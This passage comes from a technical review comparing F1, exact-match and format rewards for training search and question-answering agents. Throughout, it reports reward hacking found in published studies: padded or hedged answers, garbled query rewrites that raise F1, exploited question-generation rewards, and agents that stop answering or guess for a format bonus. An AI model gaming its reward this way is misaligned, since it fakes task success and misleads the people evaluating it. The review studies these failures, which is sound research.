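| Three F1-based rewards | 3.06 to 3.16 | 0.6% to 3.9% | 0% |

The model trained on recall chose 98% of the right tools, but fewer than a fifth of its calls were correct. Adding precision to the reward was enough to stop this.

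The result suggests that F1 prevents the worst padding, but it doesn't rule out hedging on short answers. The models trained on F1 reached tool F1 scores above 90%, so by the half-F1 rule an extra call would be worth making only if it had nearly a 50% chance of being right. On a hard question with a one-word answer, expected F1 can be 30% or lower, so a candidate with a 15% or 20% chance of being right may be worth adding.

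### Did exact match cause long answers?

One of the best-known arguments for F1 is based on hedging under an exact-match reward. In *ZEROSEARCH*, Sun, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained search agents with a language model acting as the search engine. They say that in preliminary experiments, the exact-match reward often led the policy to write very long answers to increase the chance of including the correct one, so they switched to F1.

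This explanation can't be right under strict exact match. An answer that contains the reference along with anything else scores 0, so a longer answer is no more likely to earn a reward. Sun and colleagues use strict matching to test their finished models, but they don't say which kind of matching they used in the preliminary runs, and they give no figures for those runs.

The most likely explanation is that the preliminary reward was actually a substring match, under which a policy should learn to give long answers. Answers could also have grown longer without earning more reward, because the reward provides no signal about length when every rollout in a group scores 0.

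Other studies measured the length of the whole response, including reasoning and searches, so they don't show how long the final answers were. Their results also conflict. Song and colleagues found that exact match led to shorter responses than F1. In the one comparison that Jayadas and colleagues ran for a full pass through the training data, exact match ended with longer rollouts, at 6,031 tokens compared with 3,694 under F1.

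The statement in *ZEROSEARCH* is therefore good evidence that a policy will exploit a reward for including the reference answer, but weak evidence against strict exact match. It also doesn't show that F1 eliminates hedging, since F1 would discourage very long answers but could still reward a list of two or three candidates.

### Rewriting questions to raise F1

Researchers had seen F1 training produce strange text well before search agents. In *Ask the Right Questions*, Buck, Bulian and colleagues (2017) trained a model to rewrite clues from the quiz show *Jeopardy!* for BiDAF, a separate question-answering system whose weights stayed fixed. BiDAF copied its answer from search-result snippets, and the rewriter's reward was the F1 of that answer against the reference answer for the original clue.

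At test time, the rewriter produced 20 versions of each clue, and another network chose among the resulting answers. F1 was 11.4 points higher than with BiDAF alone. According to *Analyzing Language Learned by an Active Question Answering Agent* (2018), this closed 66% of the gap between BiDAF and human performance. The rewriter had little room to hedge because BiDAF could return only a continuous stretch of text, so the higher F1 probably reflects mostly better answers.

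The rewritten questions, though, no longer read like natural language. One clue, already stripped down to keywords, was about a 2000 Jackie Chan film set in the Old West. The trained rewriter turned it into "What is is 2000 is is chan jackie chan old west might funnier name?", and BiDAF answered correctly with an F1 of 1. Buck and colleagues found that the rewriter had learned methods used by search engines, such as giving important terms more weight and reducing words to their stems. They suggest that BiDAF's task was mostly to rank short snippets by relevance, so it didn't need a grammatical question.

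Chen, Yu and Wang (2021), in *Exploring Fluent Query Reformulations with Text-to-Text Transformers and Reinforcement Learning*, tried to keep the rewrites readable. Most of their trained models wrote close to the limit of 50 tokens and often repeated themselves. A training term that discouraged repetition stopped the model from learning the task properly. They also tried a bonus for fluency:

$$R_f=\frac{1}{1+H},\qquad H=-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(y_t\mid y_{<t})$$

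Here *T* is the number of tokens in the rewrite, and *p* is the probability the rewriter assigns to each token. The bonus therefore measures how predictable the rewrite is under the rewriter's own probabilities, so repetitive text with high probabilities could also earn it. With the bonus, the model turned the Jackie Chan clue into a rambling question of more than 25 words.

Starting from a better language model helped more. Chen, Yu and Wang first trained T5, a pretrained text model, to paraphrase and tidy up questions. When they then trained it with the F1 reward, it reached an F1 of about 0.37 on new questions, close to the older rewriter's 0.38, and learned almost three times as fast. Its rewrites were easier to read, though F1 training still made them less fluent. With further training, the repetition returned, and F1 fell on new questions but not on the training questions. This looks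 like ordinary overfitting rather than over-optimisation, since F1 itself got worse on new questions.

Later work applied the same idea to conversations, where a question such as "When?" makes sense only with the earlier turns. In *Reinforced Question Rewriting for Conversational Question Answering*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2022) trained a model to rewrite such questions, first on human examples and then with F1 as the reward. The answers' F1 rose from 53.6 to 54.3, while the rewrites' word overlap with human ones, measured by ROUGE-L, fell from 74.0 to 72.1.

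The rewrites didn't necessarily get worse as their overlap with human rewrites fell. Chen, Zhao and colleagues also tried rewarding the answering system's confidence instead of F1. Overlap fell further, to 68.2, but the answers' F1 rose to 54.6, slightly above the 54.5 achieved with human rewrites. Participants in a user study found that the method could produce more accurate and detailed rewrites than the human annotators had.

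Ishii, Wilie and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Question Rewriting in Conversational Question Answering*, limited the drift in two ways. They used a KL penalty to keep the rewriter close to its starting point, and they trained the first few words of each rewrite to match the original question. Two of their examples show how differently a rise in F1 can come about:

| Original question | Rewritten question | F1 before | F1 after |
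|---|---|---|---|
| When? | When was the Excommunication published? | 0.61 | 1 |
| Why? | Why is she feeling? | 0.82 | 0.98 |

The first rewrite adds information that was missing. The second also raised the score, though it makes little sense in a conversation about why a girl was angry. An answer that already scored 0.82 probably came from the right part of the passage, so the gain may have come from a small change in where the copied text began or ended.

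F1 training raised the score on the CoQA dataset from 80.6 with the untrained rewriter to 84.7. But an answering system given the original questions without rewriting scored 84.5. Most of the improvement therefore made up for damage the untrained rewriter had caused.

In *Evaluating Rewards for Question Generation Models*, Hosking and Riedel (2019) trained models to write questions, using automatic measures of question quality as rewards. The rewards went up, but human raters did not find the questions better. Hosking and Riedel concluded that the models had learned to exploit weaknesses in the rewards.

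In all but the last of these studies, the main damage was to the questions, which the F1 reward never scored directly. Today's search agents likewise earn F1 only for their final answers, not for their queries. Odd queries do little harm if they find the right pages, but they are harder for a person to check.

### What F1-trained search agents do

Jayadas and colleagues provide some indirect evidence on whether agents trained on F1 add unnecessary words to their answers. They report exact match and substring match, and the difference is the share of answers that contain the reference along with something else. The table gives averages over seven benchmarks, with three training runs for each reward.

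| Training reward | Exact match | Substring match | Reference plus extra text |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 9.2% | 14.6% | 5.4% |
| Exact match | 27.1% | 30.0% | 2.9% |
| F1, with 0.1 for a well-formed wrong answer | 30.7% | 35.3% | 4.6% |
| F1 | 30.5% | 37.0% | 6.5% |

Training with plain F1 left the largest share of answers with extra text. This is consistent with how the rewards work, since an extra word lowers the F1 reward but reduces the exact-match reward to zero. Even so, among answers that contained the reference, the share with extra text fell from 37% before training to 18% after.

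These figures also mean that, on average, at most 6.5% of the F1-trained model's answers could have been lists containing the full reference, and many of those answers probably just added harmless detail, as in "Paris, France". The 6.5% excludes lists that missed the reference and shortened answers like "June 1943". Finding those would require reading the answers, and Jayadas and colleagues used neither human raters nor a model judge.

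DeepResearcher shows no clear sign of hedging either. If it had learned to raise F1 without getting more answers right, its F1 should be high compared with a judge's verdicts. On Natural Questions, however, it had a lower F1 than Search-R1 but scored slightly higher with the judge. The two agents also differed in other ways, and DeepResearcher's training may have been too short for such a habit to develop.

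In the chemistry study, Dariani and colleagues first trained models on worked examples and then used reinforcement learning with F1 over tool calls as the reward. With a Llama model, the second stage raised tool F1 from 94.8 to 95.9, but the share of final answers that GPT-4o-mini accepted fell from 69.5% to 64%. The reward did not depend on the final answer, so the model may have become worse at reporting its results. The drop was 11 of 200 questions and could be partly due to chance. With two Qwen models, both measures rose.

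A direct test would track F1, an independent judge's verdicts and the length of the final answers throughout a long training run. The published results for the main F1-trained agents don't include such a test. Zheng and colleagues report DeepResearcher's F1 during training, but the judge's verdicts only for the finished agent. Song and colleagues' training curves show reward, response length and the number of searches. Jayadas and colleagues trained for up to 312 steps, but without a judge. They also describe another group's study of larger search agents, in which F1 training led to a different failure, answer avoidance, where the policy stopped giving a final answer.

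## F1 against exact match in controlled training runs

Three studies trained the same search agent on F1 and on exact match and left the rest of the recipe alone. Song and colleagues, in March 2025, and Jayadas and colleagues, in September 2026, got better agents from F1. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?*, got a better agent from exact match, because F1 training led the policy to leave questions unanswered. The three recipes have little in common:

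| | Song and colleagues | Xu and colleagues | Jayadas and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Qwen2.5-7B-Base | Qwen2.5, 7B and 3B | Qwen3.5-0.8B |
| Training questions | HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA | Natural Questions, HotpotQA | MuSiQue |
| Algorithm | Reinforce++ | PPO | GRPO |
| Rollouts per question | 16 | 1 | 5 |
| Reported runs per reward | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Score for no answer, under plain F1 | 2 below a wrong answer | Same as a wrong answer | Same as a wrong answer |
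| Better reward | F1 | Exact match | F1 |

### Three match scores at seven billion parameters

Song and colleagues compared exact match, substring match and F1 as the answer reward for R1-Searcher, training on 8,148 questions. The last three columns of the table give the trained models' test scores in per cent.

| Test set | Measure | Trained on exact match | Trained on substring match | Trained on F1 |
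|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Exact match | 55.0 | 53.4 | 58.0 |
| HotpotQA | Substring match | 62.0 | 65.0 | 65.4 |
| HotpotQA | F1 | 69.3 | 68.8 | 71.9 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | Exact match | 29.0 | 51.8 | 55.4 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | Substring match | 29.0 | 59.2 | 63.6 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | F1 | 30.0 | 61.7 | 63.7 |
| Bamboogle | Exact match | 24.8 | 46.4 | 45.6 |
| Bamboogle | Substring match | 28.0 | 54.4 | 52.8 |
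| Bamboogle | F1 | 33.2 | 59.0 | 57.7 |
| Average of the three | Substring match | 39.7 | 59.5 | 60.6 |

Training with F1 beat training with substring match by about one point on average. The substring-trained model did slightly better on Bamboogle, but that benchmark has only 125 questions, so the lead comes to one or two answers. The substring-trained model also tended to write long responses with irrelevant material around the right answer. On HotpotQA, 11.6% of its answers contained the reference answer along with other text, compared with 7.4% for the F1-trained model.

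The exact-match reward came last, 21 points behind the F1 reward, and nearly all of that gap comes from two of the three datasets. The model trained with exact match trailed the F1 model by only 3 points of exact match on HotpotQA but by 26 on 2WikiMultiHopQA, even though both datasets were in the training mix. Its three scores on 2WikiMultiHopQA are also oddly close together. An exact match of 29.0% and an F1 of 30.0% mean that almost every answer either matched the reference perfectly or shared no words with it. Many rollouts may have ended without a usable answer, but Song and colleagues do not report how often the model answered. The result looks more like one run failing on one kind of question than a general weakness of the exact-match reward.

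The comparison changed the reward scale as well as the matching rule. Exact match and substring match gave 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, while F1 ranged from 0 to 1. All three rewards had a penalty of 2 for a badly formatted response, including one with no answer. This penalty equaled the gap between right and wrong answers under exact match, but was at least twice the gap between any two answers under F1. The F1 model therefore had a relatively stronger incentive to format its responses correctly, which may have helped it.

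### When F1 training stopped producing answers

Xu and colleagues worked with Search-R1, the usual baseline agent for exact-match training. In *Search-R1*, Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025) gave the agent a reward of 1 for an exact match and 0 otherwise, with no reward for correct formatting. The agent may take four actions, each a search or a final answer. If it produces neither, the program adds a note that the action was not correct and lets the agent try again. The rollout ends after the fourth action, with or without an answer.

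Xu and colleagues kept the data, the search tool and the PPO settings but used a shorter prompt that calls for searches and an answer without written reasoning. They trained for 600 steps and tested on seven benchmarks. The table gives the averages in per cent.

| Model | Training reward | Exact match | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | F1 | 39.1 | 47.1 |
| 7B | Exact match | 42.2 | 49.6 |
| 7B | F1 with penalties | 42.9 | 52.5 |
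| 3B | F1 | 28.8 | 35.0 |
| 3B | Exact match | 29.7 | 35.2 |
| 3B | F1 with penalties | 32.1 | 40.0 |

The exact-match models beat the plain F1 models even on F1, the score the F1 models were trained on. The gap on both measures was under one point at three billion parameters and about three points at seven billion. The seven-billion-parameter F1 model did better on 2WikiMultiHopQA, however, with 39.2% exact match against 36.0%.

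F1 training also produced longer answers. Over the first 250 steps, before any collapse, the mean answer length was 2.85, compared with 2.42 under exact match, and the 90th-percentile length was 4, compared with 3. This is expected, since F1 is more lenient towards extra words. Xu and colleagues attribute some of the lower accuracy to the longer answers, but they did not test this separately.

They attribute the collapse to answer avoidance. When the F1 run's score dropped sharply, the share of questions it answered dropped too, while its accuracy on the questions it answered stayed fairly steady. Skipping a small share of questions could explain the final gap. If the two 7B models were equally accurate when they answered, and the exact-match model always answered, the F1 model would need to skip only about 7% of questions to score 39.1% instead of 42.2%.

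To discourage this, Xu and colleagues subtracted a small penalty for each missing step:

$$R = F_1 - 0.1\,[\text{no search}] - 0.1\,[\text{no answer}]$$

Each bracket equals 1 if the rollout lacks that step and 0 otherwise. Training became stable, and the resulting models scored highest at both sizes.

Only the F1 runs had the penalties, so the winning models differ from the exact-match models in two respects, and exact match with the same penalties might have done as well. The comparison therefore doesn't show that F1 is the better reward once the collapse is prevented. Two further results in the paper suggest that the difference between the rewards would be small. Under REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm without PPO's second network, plain exact match reached 43.7% at 7B and 32.8% at 3B, while F1 with penalties reached 44.2% and 33.1%. These gaps of 0.5 and 0.3 points come from single runs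 and are too small to show which reward is better.

### Nine runs of a small model

Of the three groups, only Jayadas and colleagues repeated their runs. They trained their small model three times on each of three rewards: exact match, F1, and F1 with a floor of 0.1 for a well-formed wrong answer. Runs with the same random seed saw the questions in the same order. The runs stopped at different lengths because the computing budget ran out, so the fairest comparison uses each run's best checkpoint from the first 180 steps, which all nine runs completed. The scores are average exact match, in per cent, over seven benchmarks, except in the last column, which covers only the four multi-hop benchmarks.

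| Training reward | Seed 42 | Seed 43 | Seed 44 | Mean, first 180 steps | Mean, each seed's full length | Unfinished rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 30.1 | 26.4 | 24.9 | 27.1 | 29.4 | 22.8 |
| F1 | 31.3 | 28.3 | 31.8 | 30.5 | 31.8 | 12.7 |
| F1 with floor | 32.2 | 29.2 | 30.8 | 30.7 | 31.5 | 5.0 |

Exact match came last with every seed. If the reward made no difference, each of the three rewards would be equally likely to come last for a given seed, so the probability of exact match coming last with all three seeds would be (1/3)³, or about 0.037. This calculation assumes that the test was specifically for exact match coming last. A two-sided test gives 0.074, and the probability that any one of the three rewards would come last every time is 0.111. Jayadas and colleagues report all three figures, and only the first is below the usual 0.05 threshold.

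Two other features of the experiment weaken the result. The researchers chose each run's best checkpoint on the same questions they report, which inflates every score and may inflate some more than others. They judge that only the 6.9-point gap at seed 44 clearly exceeds that effect. Also, 180 steps is little more than half a pass through the training data, and exact match may simply start slowly. The exact-match run with seed 44 later climbed from 24.9% to 31.8%, past the floored F1 run at 30.9%, though plain F1 had reached 35.2% by then. Plain F1 also progressed unevenly with seed 43, slumping on the test questions between steps 130 and 190 before it recovered.

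Jayadas and colleagues suspect that too many groups tied at 0 under exact match, which gave the model nothing to learn from in those groups. Consistent with this, the exact-match runs had the smallest gradients at every seed, and in two of the three runs the policy's choices were about as random at the end as at the start. The gradients stayed within bounds throughout, so the exact-match runs were learning weakly rather than becoming unstable.

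The exact-match model's weakness was that it often failed to finish. It ran out of turns or gave no readable answer in more than a fifth of its multi-hop rollouts, which all score 0. Among completed rollouts with two searches, the search count with the highest success rate, it was right 38.6% of the time, compared with 37.8% for the F1 model and 34.1% for the floored F1 model. This comparison is rough because each model completed a different set of questions.

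Exact match did worse in this study and F1 did worse in the study by Xu and colleagues, but in both, the policy trained with the reward that did worse more often failed to answer. The small model in this study began with almost three quarters of its rollouts unanswered, and training with exact match reduced that share more slowly than training with F1. Xu and colleagues' larger F1-trained models answered at first and later stopped.

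### Reward curves on different scales

None of this would be visible from the training rewards alone, and Jayadas and colleagues warn against comparing them. At the first measurement the exact-match rate was almost the same under all three rewards, yet the average reward was 0.045 under exact match, 0.072 under F1 and 0.113 under F1 with the floor. The peaks at seed 44 are more misleading still:

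| Training reward | Highest average reward | Highest exact-match rate in training |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.216 | 21.6% |
| F1 | 0.314 | 21.9% |
| F1 with floor | 0.358 | 20.5% |

The run with the highest reward had the lowest rate of exact matches, because the reward floor gives credit for wrong answers. A higher reward may not mean more exact matches in the other two studies either. On Song and colleagues' −1 to 1 scale, a model that gets half its answers exactly right has an average reward of 0. Under F1, the same answers would average at least 0.5.

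### Why would a zero reward favour silence?

Xu and colleagues argue that since a missing answer scores the same as a wrong one, the policy can skip the effort of reasoning at no cost. But the alternative to silence isn't always a wrong answer. Suppose the policy answers with probability *s*, and its answers earn an average score of *m*. Silence earns 0, so if *m* stays fixed, the expected reward and its slope are

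$$J = s\,m,\qquad \frac{dJ}{ds}=m$$

As long as some answers earn a nonzero reward, answering more often raises the average reward. Under GRPO, a rollout with no answer gets the lowest possible score, so its advantage can never be positive. The argument is also inconsistent with the observed difference between the two rewards. Both give zero for no answer, but an answer's F1 is at least as high as its exact match, so F1 favors answering more strongly.

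The reward also includes no penalty for effort. Jin and colleagues apply no discount for delay, and Xu and colleagues follow their PPO settings. PPO usually subtracts a penalty from the reward for drifting from the starting model, so answering can lower the reward slightly, but the penalty's coefficient is only 0.001. A ten-token answer in which every token had become seven times as likely as under the starting model would lose about 0.02. Errors in the critic, PPO's second network, don't obviously favor not answering either. With these settings, a token's advantage is the final reward minus the critic's prediction before that token. The prediction is a baseline, so a bad one makes the updates noisier without biasing their average towards not answering.

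Silence and answering earn the same reward only on questions where every answer the policy gives scores 0. On these questions the policy can drift either way, and because the same weights handle all questions, the drift could spread. The penalties for silence would have their largest relative effect here. A penalty of 0.1 raises the incentive to answer by a fifth where answers average 0.5, and creates an incentive where they average 0 and there was none. The floor that Jayadas and colleagues used has much the same effect, giving 0.1 for a wrong answer and 0 for no answer. With seed 42, it raised the share of valid answers from 89.3% to 98.2% but exact match by only 0.9 points, so most of the additional answers were evidently wrong.

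This still doesn't explain why training drifts under F1 rather than exact match, since more questions score 0 under exact match. An example from the same paper suggests that the failure to submit answers may have little to do with F1. Under the longer Search-R1 prompt, which requires written reasoning, Xu and colleagues saw exact-match training collapse too. Asked when the first *Curious George* book came out, the collapsed agent found a passage that gave 1941. It then got stuck in a loop, writing "1941" between reasoning tags again and again, even after the program reminded it how to submit an answer, so it hadn't found a way to save effort. The stored reference was 1939, so submitting 1941 would have earned 0 anyway.

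Side effects of the updates can cause loops and other breakdowns. In *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Search-R1 agents with GRPO and an exact-match reward, and all four of their models collapsed within 300 steps. The probability of correct rollouts stopped rising early in training and then began to fall, while the reward was still going up. They argue that this happened because wrong rollouts often contain good steps. By step 140, about 60% of wrong rollouts opened with a search that returned the same documents as one in a correct rollout. Updates that made these rollouts less likely therefore also made searches the agent needed less likely. As the probabilities fell, the updates grew larger and more erratic, until the model wrote nonsense.

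The same could happen to the step of submitting an answer, which right and wrong answers share. But Deng and colleagues' explanation concerns GRPO, and it applies to exact match as much as to F1. The F1 runs that stopped submitting answers used PPO, which Jin and colleagues had found stable with exact match.

### When wrong answers cost more than silence

A policy does have a reason to stay silent if wrong answers lose points. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, study a scoring rule meant to discourage guessing: 1 for a right answer, −λ for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. If an answer has probability *q* of being right, its expected score is

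$$q-\lambda(1-q)=(1+\lambda)q-\lambda$$

which is positive only when *q* exceeds λ/(1 + λ). With λ = 1, a model should answer when it is more than 50% confident.

Che and colleagues prove that training can drive a model to refuse every question, including those it would get right. Their proof needs three main conditions. Answering every question must lose points on average, abstaining must be a separate action, and the decision to answer must depend on a limited internal signal that all questions share. Under these conditions, training on hard questions also makes the model less likely to answer easy ones.

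The drift is difficult to reverse. Write the probability of answering as σ(*v*), where σ is the S-shaped logistic function and *v* the model's internal score for answering, with *v*₀ its starting value. The gradient for one question is

$$\sigma'(v)\,\big[(1+\lambda)q-\lambda-\beta(v-v_0)\big]$$

The last term comes from the KL penalty, which pulls the policy back towards the starting model. As the policy stops answering, σ′(*v*) approaches 0, which shrinks both this pull and the reward signal.

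In each of three training runs of Qwen2.5-1.5B on a mixture of easy and hard questions, the median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to below 0.01 within ten steps, measured on 500 held-out questions that the model usually got right. When forced to answer, the model was still right at least 94% of the time. In control runs that removed the reward signal from the hard questions, the median stayed at 1.000. A 7B model's probability of answering also collapsed within ten steps and recovered only after more than 6,000 steps.

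Plain F1 and exact match fail the first condition. With λ = 0, the expected score of an answer is *q* under exact match and its expected F1 under F1. Neither can be negative, so answering every question can't score lower than staying silent. The collapse also follows a different course. Under the penalised rule, the average reward starts below zero and rises towards it as the model stops answering, so the training curve seems to improve, whereas Xu and colleagues saw the score fall. The second condition is also doubtful for an agent that loops instead of choosing to abstain.

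Part of the theory still applies when λ = 0. The factor σ′(*v*) remains, so a policy that had stopped answering for some other reason would get only a weak signal to start again. That might explain why answer avoidance persists, but not how it begins.

Of the three groups that compared rewards, only Song and colleagues deducted points for wrong answers. Their exact-match and substring-match rewards both amount to λ = 1. They penalized a missing answer more heavily, deducting 2, which removes the incentive to abstain. Without that deduction, either reward could have met the first condition whenever the model was right less than half the time.

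A penalty on searching can create a similar problem. *PiCA*, a 2026 study of search agents, includes a run that rewarded F1 minus a penalty for each search, which was meant to improve efficiency. Performance collapsed after step 100. Under such a reward, an agent that searches and fails scores below zero, while one that gives up immediately scores 0, so giving up is the better choice on hard questions. By contrast, Xu and colleagues penalized the agent for not acting.

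### Possible reasons for the conflict

Model size alone can't explain the results. F1 did better than exact match at 0.8 billion parameters and in one comparison at seven billion, but worse at three billion and in another comparison at seven billion. Size may still affect how much a denser reward helps, since larger models produce exact matches more often from the start. The stripped-down version of AutoRefine, a three-billion-parameter model trained with an F1 reward, scored about the same as Search-R1, so F1 brought no visible gain at that size under GRPO either.

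The choice of algorithm is a better candidate explanation. The mechanism that Jayadas and colleagues propose depends on comparing rollouts within a group. PPO uses a critic instead, so a failed rollout still gets a negative advantage if the critic expected some success. Partial credit should therefore help less under PPO, which fits the results of Xu and colleagues. But this doesn't explain why F1 did worse than exact match, or why F1 did clearly better under Reinforce++, which compares rollouts across the whole batch. Nobody has run plain F1 in the Search-R1 setting under all three algorithms. Xu and colleagues used only exact match rewards when they compared the algorithms.

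Larger groups produce fewer ties, which should help exact match, but they can also make training less stable. When Jin and colleagues trained a 7B model with exact match, average accuracy fell from 41.0% with groups of one to 36.3% with groups of three and 35.0% with groups of five. The model learned faster with larger groups, but training was more likely to collapse, and the researchers then had to fall back on an earlier checkpoint. Fewer ties may therefore help, but not enough to make up for the instability.

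The prompt could matter as much as the reward. When Xu and colleagues trained a 7B agent with an exact-match reward, shortening the prompt alone raised its average score from 40.3% to 42.2% and prevented the collapse into repeated reasoning tags. They tested plain F1 only with the shorter prompt. Jayadas and colleagues found that replacing a wordy default prompt with a minimal one multiplied the untrained model's exact match by 6.6, and they settled on one prompt before comparing rewards. Each study therefore tested its rewards from a different starting policy.

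Jayadas and colleagues suggest that the studies' results differ depending on whether answer avoidance sets in. Their own plain F1 runs gave no extra credit for answering, yet the share of training rollouts without a valid answer fell from 72% to 1% over the longest run. Sun and colleagues also trained on F1 without a format reward, and report that their model kept producing well-formed responses. Giving zero reward when there is no valid answer is therefore clearly not enough to cause answer avoidance. Jayadas and colleagues say that its trigger remains unknown.

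Chance may account for a good part of the disagreement. The small model's scores varied across seeds by 5.2 points under exact match and 3.5 under F1. Both ranges exceed the 3.1-point gap between the two rewards at 7B in the study by Xu and colleagues, who report one result for each. Larger models may vary less across seeds, but results from different laboratories differ by a similar amount. Xu and colleagues got 40.3% when they repeated the original Search-R1 recipe at 7B, while Jin and colleagues had reported 43.1% for the base model.

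Stabilising training had a larger effect than changing the reward did in either of the two most recent comparisons. Deng and colleagues kept the exact-match reward and added a loss term that takes effect only when an update lowers the probability of a step in a rollout with an average or better score. None of their four models collapsed. Average exact match was 9 to 13 points higher than the published GRPO results for the same models, and the 7B base model reached 48.0%. They did not try the method with an F1 reward.

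## Changing the rules of the score

Researchers can keep a simple match score as the reward but modify it by adding terms for format or length, changing how answers are compared with references, or correcting the references. None of these changes requires a second model to score answers during training. However, most of them weaken the reward in some other way, and few studies have tested them separately.

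### Penalties and floors for format

A program can only score an answer it can find. Zhang (2025), in *Agent-as-Tool*, therefore gives a large penalty for a missing or malformed answer:

$$R=\begin{cases}F_1 & \text{if the answer is correctly formatted}\\ -2 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

DeepResearcher does the same with −1. Zhang trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model to plan while a second agent searched. Training used only 180 questions, with 12 rollouts each. Average exact match on four multi-hop benchmarks rose from 38.4% to 40.9%, and substring match from 55.8% to 58.1%. Zhang did not run the training without the penalty, so the penalty's contribution is unknown.

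A penalty this large can shrink the advantage gap between right and wrong answers. Suppose five of 12 rollouts are right, six are wrong and one is malformed. If the malformed one scored 0, the GRPO advantages of right and wrong answers would differ by 2.0. Scoring it −2 widens the spread of rewards and reduces that difference to 1.2. With enough malformed rollouts, the group's average reward falls below zero, and a wrong answer gets a positive advantage just for being well-formed. If well-formed answers average 0.4, this happens once more than a sixth of the rollouts are malformed. That may be acceptable early in training, when the policy still has to learn the format, and the effect fades as malformed answers become rare.

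Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ReSearch*, use a small reward instead of a penalty:

$$R=\begin{cases}F_1 & \text{if } F_1>0\\ 0.1 & \text{if } F_1=0 \text{ and the format is correct}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The floor of 0.1 rewards a policy for finishing in the right format even when it can't yet answer the question. In the small-model experiments by Jayadas and colleagues, a similar floor more than halved unfinished rollouts but barely changed exact match. Oddly, formatting errors don't lower the score once the answer shares a word with the reference. The rule can also favor a wrong answer over one that contains the reference. If the reference is "Paris", a 20-word sentence containing "Paris" scores 0.095, slightly less than the 0.1 for a well-formed "Lyon".

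### When the agent learns the format and little else

A format bonus can also pull a policy away from the task. In *QuarkMedSearch*, Lin, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter search agent on hard medical questions, using a model to judge whether each answer was correct. When they added a format score as a small part of the total score, the format score rose steadily while correctness fluctuated without improving. The agent had learned to give an answer before it ran out of room, even if the answer was wrong.

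A small bonus can matter so much because GRPO divides advantages by the spread of rewards. Suppose none of eight rollouts finds the answer, but two stop and guess while six reach the length limit. With any bonus *b* for a well-formed answer, the two guesses get an advantage of 1.73 and the others get −0.58. *b* cancels out, so on such questions a bonus of 0.01 encourages guessing as strongly as a bonus of 0.5.

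Lin, Liang and colleagues fixed the problem by giving the format bonus only when the answer is correct. The table compares the four rules, with F1 set to 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

| Rollout | Penalty of 2 | Floor of 0.1 | Ungated bonus *b* | Gated bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, well formatted | 1 | 1 | 1 + *b* | 1 |
| Right, badly formatted but readable | −2 | 1 | 1 | 0.8 |
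| Wrong, well formatted | 0 | 0.1 | *b* | 0 |
| Wrong and badly formatted, or no answer | −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the gate, correctness and format improved together. The agent also finished more often, even though finishing with a wrong answer earned no reward. On the English version of BrowseComp, a benchmark of hard web-search questions, the share of completed attempts rose from 58.0% to 63.5%, and accuracy rose by 1.6 points. Lin, Liang and colleagues compare the two rewards only through training curves, so it isn't clear how much the fully trained agents would have differed.

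Wan and colleagues tested almost the same kind of bonus, a small reward for ending with an answer that the judge marked wrong, and it made almost no difference. Both groups used GRPO for these tests, so the algorithm doesn't explain the different results, but the length of the task might. The questions in *QuarkMedSearch* took an average of about 27 tool calls, and before reinforcement learning the agent failed to complete about four in ten BrowseComp attempts. On tasks that long, the bonus encourages the agent to stop early and abandon searches that might have succeeded. Wan and colleagues allowed at most ten turns and trained mostly on easier questions, so an agent that guessed early had less searching left to abandon.

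Their agent also seems to have had little trouble with formatting. When they let the trained agent recover from malformed output at test time, its average score rose only from 69.9% to 71.1%. A format reward can't add much if formatting errors lower the agent's score by about one point.

A third study, *Beyond Math and Code* (Fan, Hao and colleagues, 2026), fits this explanation. The researchers trained models to answer from memory, so the models had no search to abandon. The format reward is ungated, giving 1 for a properly closed answer and −1 otherwise. It did not stop a three-billion-parameter Llama model from improving: training on correctness and format alone raised the model's average accuracy from 30.3% to 32.6%. The explanation remains a hypothesis, because none of these groups varied the length of the task while keeping the reward fixed.

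A gate gives no signal when every rollout is wrong, so it can't teach the format to a model that starts out leaving most rollouts unanswered. Lin, Liang and colleagues avoided this problem by first training their model on examples of successful searches. A gate also requires a way to decide which answers are correct, which F1 doesn't provide. One could instead multiply F1 by 0.8 when the formatting is bad, which would keep the formatting bonus proportional to the score, but "Wilhelm Wundt" would still get half the bonus.

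### Accepting a match in either direction

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *LoongRL*, replace F1 with a rule that accepts an answer if it contains the reference or the reference contains it:

$$R=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } r \text{ appears inside } a \text{ or } a \text{ appears inside } r\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The rule is meant to accept harmless variations that exact match rejects, and it removes partial credit. Wang and colleagues trained models to answer multi-hop questions from about 16,000 tokens of documents in the prompt, so the models didn't search. They compared four rewards on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and the table gives the trained models' scores.

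| Test set | Trained on F1 | Trained on a model judge (DeepSeek-V3) | Trained on exact match | Trained on two-way match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 79.5 | 80.0 | 82.7 | 83.1 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 86.4 | 87.6 | 91.3 | 91.1 |
| MuSiQue | 58.0 | 60.0 | 66.3 | 65.6 |
| NarrativeQA | 46.6 | 52.3 | 51.0 | 58.4 |
| QASPER | 55.0 | 54.5 | 54.9 | 63.6 |
| Average | 65.1 | 66.9 | 69.2 | 72.4 |

(The paper prints the judge's average as 65.2, but the five scores average 66.9.)

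Two-way matching beat F1 by 7.3 points on average. Its advantage over exact match came entirely from NarrativeQA (questions about stories) and QASPER (questions about research papers), neither of which was in the training data. On the three multi-hop datasets the model did train on, exact match averaged 80.1 and two-way matching 79.9. So the looser rule did not help with the short Wikipedia answers that most search agents are trained to give.

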